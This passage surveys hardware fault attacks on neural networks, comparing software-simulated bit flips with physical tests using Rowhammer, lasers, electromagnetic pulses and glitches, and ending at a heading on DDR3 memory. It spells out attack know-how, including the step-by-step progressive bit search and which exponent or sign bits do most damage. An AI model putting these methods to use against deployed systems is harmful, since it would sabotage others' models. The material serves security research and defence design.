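# Simulated and physical tests of hardware fault attacks on neural networks

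## How hardware faults change a neural network, and how they are simulated

A hardware fault attack changes a neural network's output by disturbing the memory that holds the network's numbers or the chip that computes with them. Sometimes changing a single stored bit from 0 to 1 is enough to ruin the network. In other attacks, the processor skips one step of its program at a critical moment.

The idea of attacking a system through hardware faults comes from cryptography. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introductory survey, traces it to a 1997 theoretical paper on breaking encryption with hardware errors. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one correct and one faulty signature were enough to break the RSA signature scheme. *DeepBaR* (2024) dates the first proposal to attack neural networks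 this way to 2017, and the first practical attack, which used a laser, to 2018.

Researchers use the term fault injection both for causing an error in a real device (a physical fault) and for imitating one in software, usually by changing a stored weight before running the network (a simulated fault). Much of the literature on attacking neural networks relies on simulated faults, but a real device may not produce the simulated error.

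Engineers who study reliability also inject faults, to learn how cosmic rays or an ageing chip affect a network. They mostly study the effect of a typical error, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging one, so average figures from reliability work are of little use for judging attacks.

### From weights to bits

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference. Networks for images are often convolutional, meaning they slide small grids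 of weights, typically three by three, across the whole picture, so one wrong weight can affect the result at every position.

The networks studied vary enormously in size. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, used a network with 70,914 parameters (weights and biases) to sort pictures of clothes on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, counted 93 million bits of weights in ResNet-18, an image classifier often used in this field, even at eight bits per weight.

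What a flipped bit does to a weight depends on how the computer writes the weight down. The standard full-precision format is the 32-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

Here s is the sign bit, e is the whole number formed by the eight exponent bits, and m is the mantissa, the 23 bits after the binary point. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), a study of single bit flips, uses the weight 0.15625 as an example. This weight equals 1.25 × 2^−3, so its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the sixteenth mantissa bit adds 2^−19 to the weight and gives about 0.1562519. (The paper prints 0.15625828, which no single flip produces.) An error that small would almost never change an answer. Flipping the top exponent bit instead changes the stored exponent to 11111100, or 252, and the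 weight becomes 1.25 × 2^125, about 5 × 10^37.

Like 0.15625, nearly all trained weights lie between −2 and 2, where the top exponent bit is always 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2^128 if its magnitude is below 1. If its magnitude is at least 1 but below 2, the result is infinity or an invalid number. A weight multiplied by 2^128 usually makes its term far larger than the others in any sum it enters. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight, which is far less dangerous.

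The same thing happens on real chips. In workshop slides, Dumont (2022) shows a laser setting one bit while a processor was loading the number 2.0. The processor received 512 instead, so multiplying by 4 gave 2,048 rather than 8.

Shorter floating-point formats reduce the effect but do not eliminate it. The 16-bit format has five exponent bits and a maximum of about 65,500 (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026, *The Weight of a Bit*). In that format, the same flip would turn 0.15625 into 10,240.

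Small devices usually store quantised weights, which are small integers, often of eight bits. Each layer then has a step size Δw, and a weight is a whole number of steps. Rakin and colleagues set the step so that the layer's largest weight comes to 127 steps, and they store the integer in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, in which the top bit counts negatively:

w / Δw = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

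Suppose that the largest weight in the layer is 127/128, which makes the step 1/128. The weight 0.15625 is then stored as the integer 20, or 00010100. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128 and gives −108, which represents −0.84375. The new weight has the wrong sign and is more than five times the original size, but it is still within the layer's normal range. A single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight. With four-bit integers, the limit is similar relative to the largest weight (8 steps, where the largest weight is 7), but flipping even the lowest bit changes a weight by a seventh of the maximum.

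This ceiling explains why attacks on quantised networks have to search for the right bits, whereas flipping almost any top exponent bit works against a floating-point network. But it does not protect every part of a quantised network. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that common software keeps biases and some other small sets of numbers at higher precision, often 32 bits.

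### Physical causes

Unlike the other methods, Rowhammer needs no contact with the hardware. Main memory (DRAM) holds each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell at short intervals. If a program keeps accessing one row of cells, the neighbouring rows leak faster, and some cells lose their value before the next refresh. Mutlu (2023), one of the discoverers, recalls in *Retrospective* that more than 80% of the modules his group tested, from the three major manufacturers, were vulnerable. A program without special privileges can carry out the attack if it runs on the same physical machine as the network. But only some cells ever flip, and only once the number of accesses between two refreshes passes a threshold (*JENGA*, 2026). The locations of these cells, and whether they flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, vary from chip to chip. The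 attacker therefore has to place the weight in memory so that the bit to be changed sits in a cell that flips in the needed direction. Most recent modules also have a built-in countermeasure, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed it.

A laser works on a much finer scale, with a precision that no other method matches. Light that strikes a sensitive point in the silicon creates a small current, which shifts the local voltage and changes a bit. The attacker must have the chip in hand and open its package, which is laborious and can destroy the chip. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) could target any single bit of a 32-bit word as a microcontroller read it from flash memory, but they could only change it from 0 to 1.

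Electromagnetic pulses come from a small coil held just above the chip. The pulse induces brief currents in the chip's wiring, which can flip bits in memory, upset the timing of the logic or garble an instruction. The attacker has to get close to the chip but usually doesn't need to open its package. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, removed only the plastic case of the accelerator they tested. They also acknowledge that researchers do not fully understand how a pulse produces a particular wrong bit in any commercial chip, which matters for anyone trying to simulate such pulses.

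Clock and voltage glitches can make a chip record wrong values by disrupting its timing. Signals inside the chip must settle before the next tick of the clock, when storage elements record them. An early tick leaves too little time for this, and a dip in the supply voltage slows the signals down. Liu and colleagues treat the two as one method because experiments showed that both produce the same faults. Glitches are imprecise because the supply and clock serve the whole chip or large parts of it. They normally require a connection to the device, though *DeepBaR* cites two attacks, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey, that worked remotely by misusing a processor's own power-management software.

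The methods also differ in how often they work. Liu and colleagues quote success rates of 1.4% for glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and close to 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a single experiment on a particular target, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates. In a simulation, every attempt to inject a fault succeeds unless the experimenter sets a lower rate.

### Fault models and what the attacker knows

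Before running a simulation, a researcher has to choose a fault model, which is an assumption about which errors can occur, where, how many, and how precisely the attacker can choose them. Common choices are a bit flip, a bit that can only change in one direction, a random change to a whole byte, a "stuck" bit that keeps its value whatever the chip writes to it, and an instruction skip. *SNIFF* (2020) ranks the bit flip as the most advanced of the usual fault types because it lets the attacker pinpoint one bit, and treats the random byte change as a relaxed version of it.

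These assumptions tend to be simpler than real hardware faults. *TreeFI* (2026) assumes independent single-bit errors but acknowledges that real faults may affect several bits at once and may be related to each other. Similarly, *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) assumes that the attacker can skip exactly one instruction, an effect that earlier experiments had produced with clock glitches, voltage glitches and lasers. However, *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports that electromagnetic pulses can skip several instructions in a row.

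Studies also make a separate assumption about what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and the exact value of every weight, and usually has some test data. Most attacks that search for the most harmful bits need all of this, because they calculate how strongly each bit affects the network's error. A black-box attacker has none of this information and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Abumandour and colleagues assume an intermediate case, in which the attacker has worked out the architecture but not the weights. Access to the hardware does not determine how much an attacker knows, since someone holding a coil over a chip may not know what network is running on it.

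### Levels of simulation

The cheapest way to simulate faults is to change numbers inside a framework such as PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, because this needs no special hardware. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a typical tool. The user adds a few function calls to a program that already runs a trained network. The tool then alters weights or the outputs of neurons, either by replacing the number or by flipping any bits the user chooses, and records the values before and after.

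Software fault injection leaves out most of the hardware. A weight in PyTorch isn't tied to a location on a chip, so the simulation cannot show what happens when an error strikes a circuit that many calculations share. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that one flipped bit in a hardware register can cause several wrong outputs where software injection might show one. Kučerák and colleagues add that changing weights cannot reproduce a corrupted program flow, or a pulse that hits data as it moves between parts of the chip. Software injection can also overstate the damage. According to *Thales* (2022), it assumes that a flipped weight spoils every output that depends on it, which is not how short-lived errors in an accelerator behave. *Thales* also objects that simply averaging over software faults treats every location as equally likely to fail.

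These objections are weaker for weights stored in main memory. A bit flipped by Rowhammer stays flipped until something overwrites it, and every inference until then uses the wrong weight, as in a PyTorch simulation. But the simulation may flip a bit that Rowhammer could not flip in real memory, or could not flip without also flipping others.

Researchers can also simulate faults at a lower level, by tampering with the program as the processor executes it. In the simplest version, they replace one instruction with another that does nothing and check the network's answer. More elaborate tools corrupt the values that instructions read or write. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, compared this approach with changing weights on three image classifiers. Their instruction-level tests ran on a real graphics processor, but software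 produced the faults, so these still count as simulated. Changing single weight bits altered the predicted class in at most about 10% of cases and never crashed the program. Instruction-level faults altered it in up to 31%, and when they struck registers in the network MobileNetV2, as many as 47.5% ended in a crash or a hang. The two sets of results are not fully comparable, because the instruction-level faults were permanent and a stuck bit in a register can damage many values in turn. Still, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer would sometimes have got a crash or a hang instead, and a simulation confined to the weights would not have revealed this.

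Instruction-level simulation does not model what determines which instruction fails. A simulated instruction skip happens every time and changes nothing else, whereas a real pulse can miss its target.

The most detailed simulations model the circuit, either at register-transfer level, which follows data from register to register in each clock cycle, or at gate level, which follows individual logic gates. These simulations are slow. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) cites a seven-layer convolutional network that took about 25 minutes for a single inference at register-transfer level. At that speed, testing one fault on 10,000 images would take nearly half a year. Researchers therefore pick small networks, such as the digit recogniser LeNet in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), or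 simulate only part of the chip. Tonetto and colleagues modelled only the grid of multipliers that the fault strikes and ran the rest of the network in PyTorch, which was on average only 6% slower than simulating faults purely in software.

A circuit model requires the chip's design, which manufacturers of commercial accelerators seldom publish. Even a perfect model of the logic omits the laser or coil that would determine which register flips in a real attack, so somebody has to choose the register. The model also omits differences between individual chips. Ruospo and colleagues cite tests on sixteen programmable chips of one type and ten of another in which the effects of the same injected faults varied from chip to chip and with temperature.

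### Measures of damage and kinds of test

Most studies measure damage by accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Relative accuracy drop, the measure that both Hong and colleagues and Esposito and colleagues use, compares accuracy before and after the fault:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points, but a relative drop of 0.25. When faults reduce a network to guessing, the relative drop depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, guessing is still right 10% of the time, so a network that starts at 80% has a relative drop of 0.875. With a thousand classes, the drop is 0.999.

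Backdoors need two other measures because the attacker wants the network to work normally until a trigger appears. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and a good backdoor barely changes it. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Abumandour and colleagues, whose attack has no trigger, instead use the term for the share of repeated runs in which the network fell to random guessing, so the two kinds of percentage should not be compared directly.

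None of these measures shows whether a physical fault took place. In a table of earlier work, Breier and colleagues list two well-known attacks as "memory fault via Rowhammer" in one column and "simulated attack" in the next. Both entries are correct because the attacks were meant to use Rowhammer, but the accuracy figures came from changing numbers in software.

In a fully simulated study, the researcher chooses the bits, changes them in software and measures the result. This can show that certain errors would wreck a network, but not that any device would produce them.

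Other studies simulate only the bit flips that were recorded when a real memory module was disturbed. Hong and colleagues did this in the later part of their study, with records from 12 memory set-ups. The network was not in that memory when the flips happened, so the accuracy figure is still a calculation.

In an end-to-end physical test, researchers disturb the device that holds or runs the network and measure the network's outputs. Kučerák and colleagues ran such a test on three image classifiers on Intel's accelerator stick. After some pulses, they could not measure accuracy because the stick hung until they cut its power.

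A single paper can contain more than one kind of test. Abumandour and colleagues first assumed they could flip any bit they chose. They then simulated memory in which only a small fraction of cells can flip, down to one in a hundred million. This simulation is more restrictive than the first, but it is not based on measurements of a particular memory module. Finally, they ran the attack on a server with ordinary memory, which produced the paper's only hardware results.

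## Why many studies stay in simulation, and which networks they use

Most published studies of hardware faults in neural networks use simulation or something close to it. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2023) reviews research on accidental faults, and its updated version covers papers from January 2019 to March 2024. It classifies 76 technical papers, and its table shows how researchers produced the faults in 55 of them. Thirty-two papers used simulation alone, and 19 of those did not target a particular kind of chip. Thirteen used only emulation, in which a tool writes the error into a working chip, and three combined emulation with simulation. One used mathematical analysis. The remaining six exposed hardware to radiation, the only physical cause of faults in the table.

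The other 21 papers propose protections, and the table doesn't list how they produced faults. Many of them also used simulators, though at least one added a radiation test. Because the review excludes deliberate attacks, its counts reflect the practices of reliability engineers, who use many of the same tools as attack researchers.

Attack research was similar in 2021. Dumont and colleagues examined four attacks from the previous few years, three of which had only been simulated. In the fourth, DeepLaser, a laser disturbed a microcontroller while it computed an activation function, such as ReLU. The DeepLaser researchers then simulated the effect of such faults on a whole network that recognises digits. Up to 40% of the neurons in its last hidden layer had to fail before half the answers were wrong. Dumont and colleagues missed at least one physical attack, a 2020 attack that used clock glitches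 on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire.

That attack does appear in a table that Hommes and colleagues published in July 2026. It lists 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks, which break down by year as follows:

| Year | Attacks | On microcontrollers | On FPGAs | On other devices | Using a laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
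| 2020 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The single "other device" is Intel's accelerator stick. Physical tests are becoming more common, since seven of the 17 date from 2025 or 2026, but the total is only a rough guide. Three of the laser entries involve the same model of 8-bit chip and the same three instructions, so they hardly count as separate evidence. But the table also omits the tests that Kučerák and colleagues published in May 2026, as well as Rowhammer, which Hommes and colleagues discuss separately.

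Rowhammer is a large omission. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) reports that Rowhammer accounts for 45.5% of papers on bit-flip attacks, more than any other method. However, this isn't a count of hardware tests.

### What a physical test costs

Equipment is the obvious obstacle to physical tests, but its price varies enormously by method. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) collects figures from the literature. A circuit board costing about $30 produced the voltage glitches that broke into protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and a platform for clock glitches cost less than $130. A working set-up for electromagnetic pulses cost about $30,000. For lasers, the paper gives a figure of under $50,000 in the text but about $100,000 in the table notes. Rowhammer needs only an ordinary computer.

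The main advantage of expensive fault injection equipment is precision. Breier and Hou observe that most attacks on neural networks assume the attacker can flip exactly the bit they choose. Cheap methods can cause real faults, but these tend to differ from the simulated ones.

Using a laser adds work because the experimenter must open the chip, usually from the back, since other components shield the front. The experimenter may then have to thin the silicon with expensive machinery. Even on a well-prepared chip, leftover plastic can block the beam. Dumont and colleagues got no faults in one spot of a flash memory for this reason.

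Hardware experiments also take skill. The $30 attacks on Intel and AMD required deep knowledge of those processors, and Bolchini and colleagues say that emulation requires hardware expertise that a team specialising in deep learning may not have.

Attack equipment has been getting cheaper. Breier and Hou cite a laser set-up from 2020 that cost less than $500 to build, and a commercial pulse generator for about $3,300. Kučerák and colleagues used that generator in 2026 and moved their coil with the mechanism of a 3D printer instead of a laboratory positioning table. None of the seven physical attacks from 2025 and 2026 in the table used a laser, which fits this trend. But the newer set-ups have limits. Kučerák and colleagues timed their pulses through ordinary software, which left an uncertainty of milliseconds, so they could not aim at one layer of the network.

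Money therefore now explains the shortage of laser tests better than the shortage of physical tests in general. Time is harder to save, because an experimenter with a coil first has to find a place where a pulse has a useful effect. Kučerák and colleagues calculated that even a fairly coarse grid of positions and pulse strengths would contain more than a million points. They used an optimisation program to choose among them, and the search took about 16,000 trials. In a separate scan, they fired pulses at 2,750 random points while the network was loaded but not yet running, and only three of those pulses ruined its accuracy.

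They then ran 1,536 trials at one productive spot. In 313 of them, about one in five, the stick failed and they had to cut its power. The failure rate ranged from 12% to 40%, depending on the network and the timing of the pulse. They had chosen this spot partly because pulses there caused few such failures.

Simulating faults is much faster than causing them physically. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a test of stuck bits in the weights of a digit recogniser similar to LeNet. One inference took about 47 milliseconds on a server. They tried 37,684 faults on 37 images each, which would take about 18 hours if the inferences were run one after another.

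They could stop at that number because a simulation has a complete list of possible faults, from which the researcher can draw at random. The number of faults to draw is

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure, which researchers set to 0.5 when they don't know it. The largest layer of the digit recogniser had about 206 million possible faults, since each of the 32 bits in each weight could stick at 0 or at 1. With a margin of error of one percentage point, the formula gives a sample of 9,604. A layer ten times as large would need almost the same sample size. Researchers can't sample this way with a coil, because it cannot hit the specific bits drawn.

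Random sampling suits reliability studies better than attack studies, because it will probably miss a handful of disastrous bits. Rakin and colleagues wrecked ResNet-18 by flipping 13 particular bits out of 93 million. A random sample of 9,604 bits has about a 1 in 750 chance of containing any of those 13. Attack studies therefore use search methods to find the worst bits, since testing every bit would take too long.

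Making tests more realistic without physical faults usually makes them slower. *MRFI* (2023) puts the running time of hardware-level simulation at tens to thousands of times normal, whereas a well-written tool for changing weights in PyTorch adds almost nothing. Emulation recovers much of the lost speed. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) presents an FPGA accelerator with built-in fault injection that runs all of ResNet-18 at 217 inferences per second. The software simulator it was compared with managed 5.8 per second for just two layers.

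Physical results also may not hold for another chip. Kučerák and colleagues got all their figures from a single stick. They had no second one to test, and they don't claim that another stick would have its sensitive spots in the same places. With a PyTorch simulation, another laboratory can flip exactly the same bits.

Results also don't carry over reliably from one network to another. Ruospo and colleagues warn that every network needs its own analysis, and that even updating the weights could change the outcome. This is a reason to test many networks, which takes much less work in software than with a laser.

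### Large networks in software, small ones on chips

Simulated attacks have mostly targeted image classifiers, especially ResNet and an older family called VGG. The test images usually come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Software makes it easy to cover several designs, and one simulation in the review by Bolchini and colleagues tested four well-known classifiers. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* lists other targets that had been attacked by early 2023, including translation models and vision transformers, which apply the design behind modern language models to images. Simulated attacks on large language models have followed.

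Physical tests mostly use far smaller networks than simulations do, largely because of memory limits. The microcontroller that Dumont and colleagues hit with a laser has 128 kilobytes of flash memory. ResNet-18 at eight bits per weight needs about 11.6 million bytes, roughly 90 times as much. Even the digit recogniser that Ruospo and colleagues simulated, which is small by software standards, is far too large to fit, with 3.3 million weights that take up about 13 million bytes at full precision. On microcontrollers, researchers therefore use networks such as the 70,914-parameter clothes classifier of Gaine and colleagues. Hommes and colleagues likewise used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in their experiments.

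The choice of device keeps these networks small. Kučerák and colleagues ran ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50 and VGG-11, all trained on ImageNet, on Intel's stick. Simulations use the same kinds of network, and the pulses disrupted all three. Rowhammer tests can also use large networks because they take place in the main memory of full-sized computers.

Network size matters because larger networks can be harder or easier to attack, depending on the attack. Hommes and colleagues report that DeepLaser needed between five and 15 faults and became less effective as networks gained neurons. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* finds that larger networks are more vulnerable to flipped weights. Both findings are plausible. Switching off one neuron in a wide layer has little effect because it removes only one contribution among many. But the survey also finds that the proportion of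 vulnerable weights is similar across designs, so a larger network gives the attacker more of them to choose from.

The faults also differ. In six of the 17 physical attacks, the processor skipped instructions rather than reading a wrong weight. So when a laser test on a small network and a simulation on ResNet-18 give different results, the cause could be the network, the type of fault or the hardware. To separate these causes, a study would have to test the same network with the same intended fault both physically and in simulation, and few studies do.

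### The argument over unrealistic attackers

A better reason for simulation than convenience is that nobody designing a protection today knows what equipment an attacker will have in five years, so it is safer to overestimate the attacker than to underestimate them. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* gives this as the reason why work on defences so often assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network. The history of fault injection offers some support, since few people would have expected a program to flip bits in memory it had no permission to access until researchers described Rowhammer in 2014. A network that withstands every possible set of ten flipped bits also withstands whichever ten a particular memory module can produce.

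This reasoning works only if the simulated attacker can do everything a real one can. The simulated attacker is usually stronger in one way, because it can choose any bit of any weight, but weaker in others, because it cannot skip an instruction, corrupt an accelerator's settings or flip a neighbouring bit by accident. A defence that passes the simulated test may be useless against these faults.

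There are far too many possible sets of bit flips to test a defence against all of them, so researchers test it against the flips that a particular search program selects. For quantised weights, that program tends to select the top bit. Several defences in the survey take advantage of this. RREC scrambles the order of the bits so that the attacker cannot tell which is the top one. LIMA adjusts the lowest bits of the weights to match the top ones, so that a flipped top bit shows up as a mismatch. In real memory, an attacker may be unable to flip those top bits and would have to flip others instead. The survey describes a later study showing that earlier work had overestimated what Rowhammer can do.

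It is still disputed whether such defences would fail against less convenient bits, and settling this would take a hardware attack that gets past one of them. There is firmer evidence that the assumptions behind a defence can fail on real devices. Many proposals detect changed weights by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if the data change, and comparing it with a stored value. Kučerák and colleagues could not easily have done this on Intel's stick, because its standard software has no function for reading the weights back. They also found that pulses could corrupt a network that was loaded and waiting, so a check at loading time would have missed the corruption. They recommend classifying a few known images from time to time to see whether the answers have changed, which is cruder but does not require access to the weights.

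Overestimating the attacker also wastes resources. Breier and Hou point out that every countermeasure uses power, time or space, and they advise weighing that overhead against the actual risk. On a small device, protection against an attacker who can flip any bit may use up resources needed to defend against a more likely attack.

Worst-case reasoning can also justify physical tests. Dumont and colleagues use it to argue for laser tests, because among real attacks, laser attacks come closest to what an ideal attacker could do. Laboratories that certify security-critical chips already reason this way and use lasers as their standard tool.

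Repeatability is an advantage of simulation, but a smaller one than it seems. Kučerák and colleagues repeated one series of 64 pulses on two different days, and the number of runs in each category (unharmed, slightly damaged, ruined or crashed) differed by at most one. Individual outcomes were less predictable. In some of the ruined runs, the network gave the same wrong answer to every image, but that answer changed from run to run even with identical pulse settings. The stable rates are therefore useful to an attacker who only wants to break the network, but not to one who needs a particular wrong answer.

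Results from repeatable simulations can also conflict. Bolchini and colleagues describe one simulation in which eight-bit weights could make networks less resilient, and another in which quantisation made them much more resilient. Ruospo and colleagues found that stuck bits did more harm in the convolutional layers of their digit recogniser than in the later layers, whereas earlier work on brief errors had found the reverse. Other laboratories could reproduce each result, but the results depend on the assumed fault.

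An inaccurate fault model also limits the value of simulating many networks, because every simulation repeats the same error. Many researchers know this. Ruospo and colleagues concede that the accuracy of software-level fault models "is not very high". Liu and colleagues see a critical gap between how hardware and software studies model faults, and Esposito and colleagues complain that most reliability studies choose the easy, fast method and neglect its inaccuracy. The usual excuse, given in *TreeFI*, is that more realistic faults would require detailed hardware measurements outside the scope of the study.

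Overall, the objections weaken claims that an attack works more than claims that it fails. If a thorough search finds no harmful set of weight bits even when every bit is available, an attacker restricted by real memory is unlikely to do better with the same kind of fault. A successful simulated attack still needs a hardware test, but simulation is a sensible way to decide which attacks are worth that expense.

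Some researchers try to keep the breadth of simulation while using measured faults. Bolchini and colleagues describe a study in which researchers irradiated a memory chip, recorded which error patterns appeared and how often, and then applied those patterns in software to several versions of LeNet. This removes much of the guesswork from the fault model, but such patterns are hard to reuse. Ruospo and colleagues note that errors arising in a processor or accelerator depend on the particular hardware and on how it schedules the network's calculations, so a new chip requires new measurements.

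## Bit flips that destroy accuracy, from software search to real memory

The earliest attacks on a network's stored parameters existed only in software. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) proposed two in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*. The single bias attack raises one bias to an extremely large value. A classifier chooses the class with the largest output, so a huge bias on one output makes it choose that class for any picture. The gradient descent attack makes smaller changes to the parameters, chosen so that the network misclassifies one input while other inputs are affected as little as possible. Dumont lists both as simulations.

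A program can write any number into a bias, but flipping one bit of a 32-bit floating-point number can produce only 32 new values, most of them within a factor of two of the old one. One flip can be enough for the single bias attack, because flipping the top exponent bit of a small positive bias usually makes it huge. The gradient descent attack needs specific small changes, each of which could take several flips in the same number.

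### Single flips in floating-point networks

In 2019, Hong and colleagues measured how many of a network's parameters could do serious damage if one bit flipped. They tested 19 full-precision image classifiers: eight for MNIST (handwritten digits), six for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if it had at least one bit whose flip lowered accuracy by more than 10% in relative terms. This threshold is fairly low, since a 10% drop would take their ResNet-50 from 76% to about 68.5%, which is still far better than guessing.

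On the digit networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and ran all 10,000 test images after each flip. Even the smallest network, with 21,840 parameters, required almost 700,000 flips. The same test on the ImageNet version of VGG16, with 138 million parameters, would have taken an estimated 942 days on their computing cluster, so they took shortcuts on the larger networks. On CIFAR-10, they flipped only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. On ImageNet, they also drew 20,000 parameters at random, flipped only the top exponent bit of each, and repeated the draw five times.

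In 18 of the 19 networks, between 41% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. The figure is close to half because of ReLU. When a flip greatly increases the magnitude of a negative weight, the resulting sum is usually very negative and ReLU turns it into zero, but ReLU lets through the large positive sums caused by flips in positive weights. The remaining network used PReLU, a variant that lets negative values pass, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable. Most of the networks also had at least one parameter where a single flip caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.9.

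In the five networks where Hong and colleagues counted flip directions, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1, as the floating-point format would suggest.

For the Rowhammer part of their study, they first built the whole attack on a physical machine. After preliminary tests, they decided that results from their own memory modules would be hard to generalise, so they published only simulations based on bit flips that other researchers had recorded on 12 memory set-ups. The number of cells that flipped from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 to 21,538 across those set-ups.

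Hong and colleagues simulated two attackers. The first knows the network and can place a chosen part of it in a chosen piece of memory. Before finding a usable flip, this attacker would have to disturb four memory rows in the best set-up, 64 in the median case and 4,679 in the worst. At the speed they assumed, that would take between about one second and 16 minutes.

These counts were identical for all five ImageNet networks. Weights are placed in physical memory in 4-kilobyte blocks called pages. Each page holds 1,024 full-precision parameters, so a top exponent bit can be in only 1,024 places within a page. Each network has so many vulnerable parameters that, across its pages, they occupy all of these places. The attacker can therefore use the first suitable flip found in memory, and the choice of network makes little difference.

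The second attacker has no control over where the flips land. Hong and colleagues tested this case only on VGG16, with 25 runs for each memory set-up and at most 300 attempts per run. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs damaged the network, but the number ranged from 24 in the most vulnerable set-up to one in the least vulnerable. That one success came from a single flip, which caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.9992.

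Only six of the 300 runs ended in a crash. A real machine would probably crash more often, because the simulated flips could land only in the memory of the program running the network. A real attacker who can't control where the flips land might also hit the operating system. Hong and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that even an attacker with limited knowledge can strongly influence where programs are placed in memory.

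Quantisation changed the result completely. In an 8-bit version of one digit network, none of the 62,600 parameters was vulnerable to a single flip.

### Searching for the worst bits

An attacker who wants to ruin a quantised network needs to flip several carefully chosen bits. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

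Their solution, progressive bit search, uses the same mathematics as training. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly it would change if a given weight moved slightly. Training moves the weights so that the loss falls, and the attack flips bits so that it rises. The search works as follows:

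1. Run a small set of images through the network (256 for ImageNet) and calculate the gradient for every stored bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, flip it, measure the loss on the same images, and restore the bit.
3. Compare the layers, and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.
4. Recalculate the gradients for the damaged network and repeat until its accuracy is close to guessing.

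This is a white-box attack, but the attacker doesn't need labeled images, because the search uses the undamaged network's outputs as the correct answers.

The gradient of a bit follows from the formula for two's complement. If L is the loss, then for the lower seven bits of an 8-bit weight

∂L/∂b_i = 2^i × Δw × ∂L/∂w

and for the top bit the factor 2^i becomes −128. The top bit's gradient is thus twice as large as the next bit's and 128 times as large as the lowest bit's, which is why the search tends to select top bits.

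The second step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and flipping the top bit is the largest change that one flip can make to an 8-bit weight. Flipping a bit with a large gradient may therefore do little harm. Testing the candidates catches some of these mistakes and takes little computation, because a single gradient calculation ranks all 93 million bits of ResNet-18 and the search then needs only one test per layer.

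Flipping 13 bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Thirteen is the median of five searches that started from different images. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each needed 11 flips, and AlexNet, an older classifier with 61 million weights, needed 17.

The number of flips needed varied widely between searches. On CIFAR-10, five searches on an 8-bit ResNet-20 needed 7, 10, 10, 12 and 17 flips, and five on the slightly deeper ResNet-32 needed between 8 and 31. Storing the weights in four or six bits instead of eight made no clear difference.

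The location of the flips mattered more. When Rakin and colleagues limited the search to the first layer of VGG16, 20 flips reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. They attribute the difference to early errors growing as they pass through later layers, but add that this explanation may not hold for every design.

None of these flips took place in physical memory. Rakin and colleagues assumed, based on earlier Rowhammer research, that an attacker could flip a single bit at any address.

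### The search on DDR3 memory
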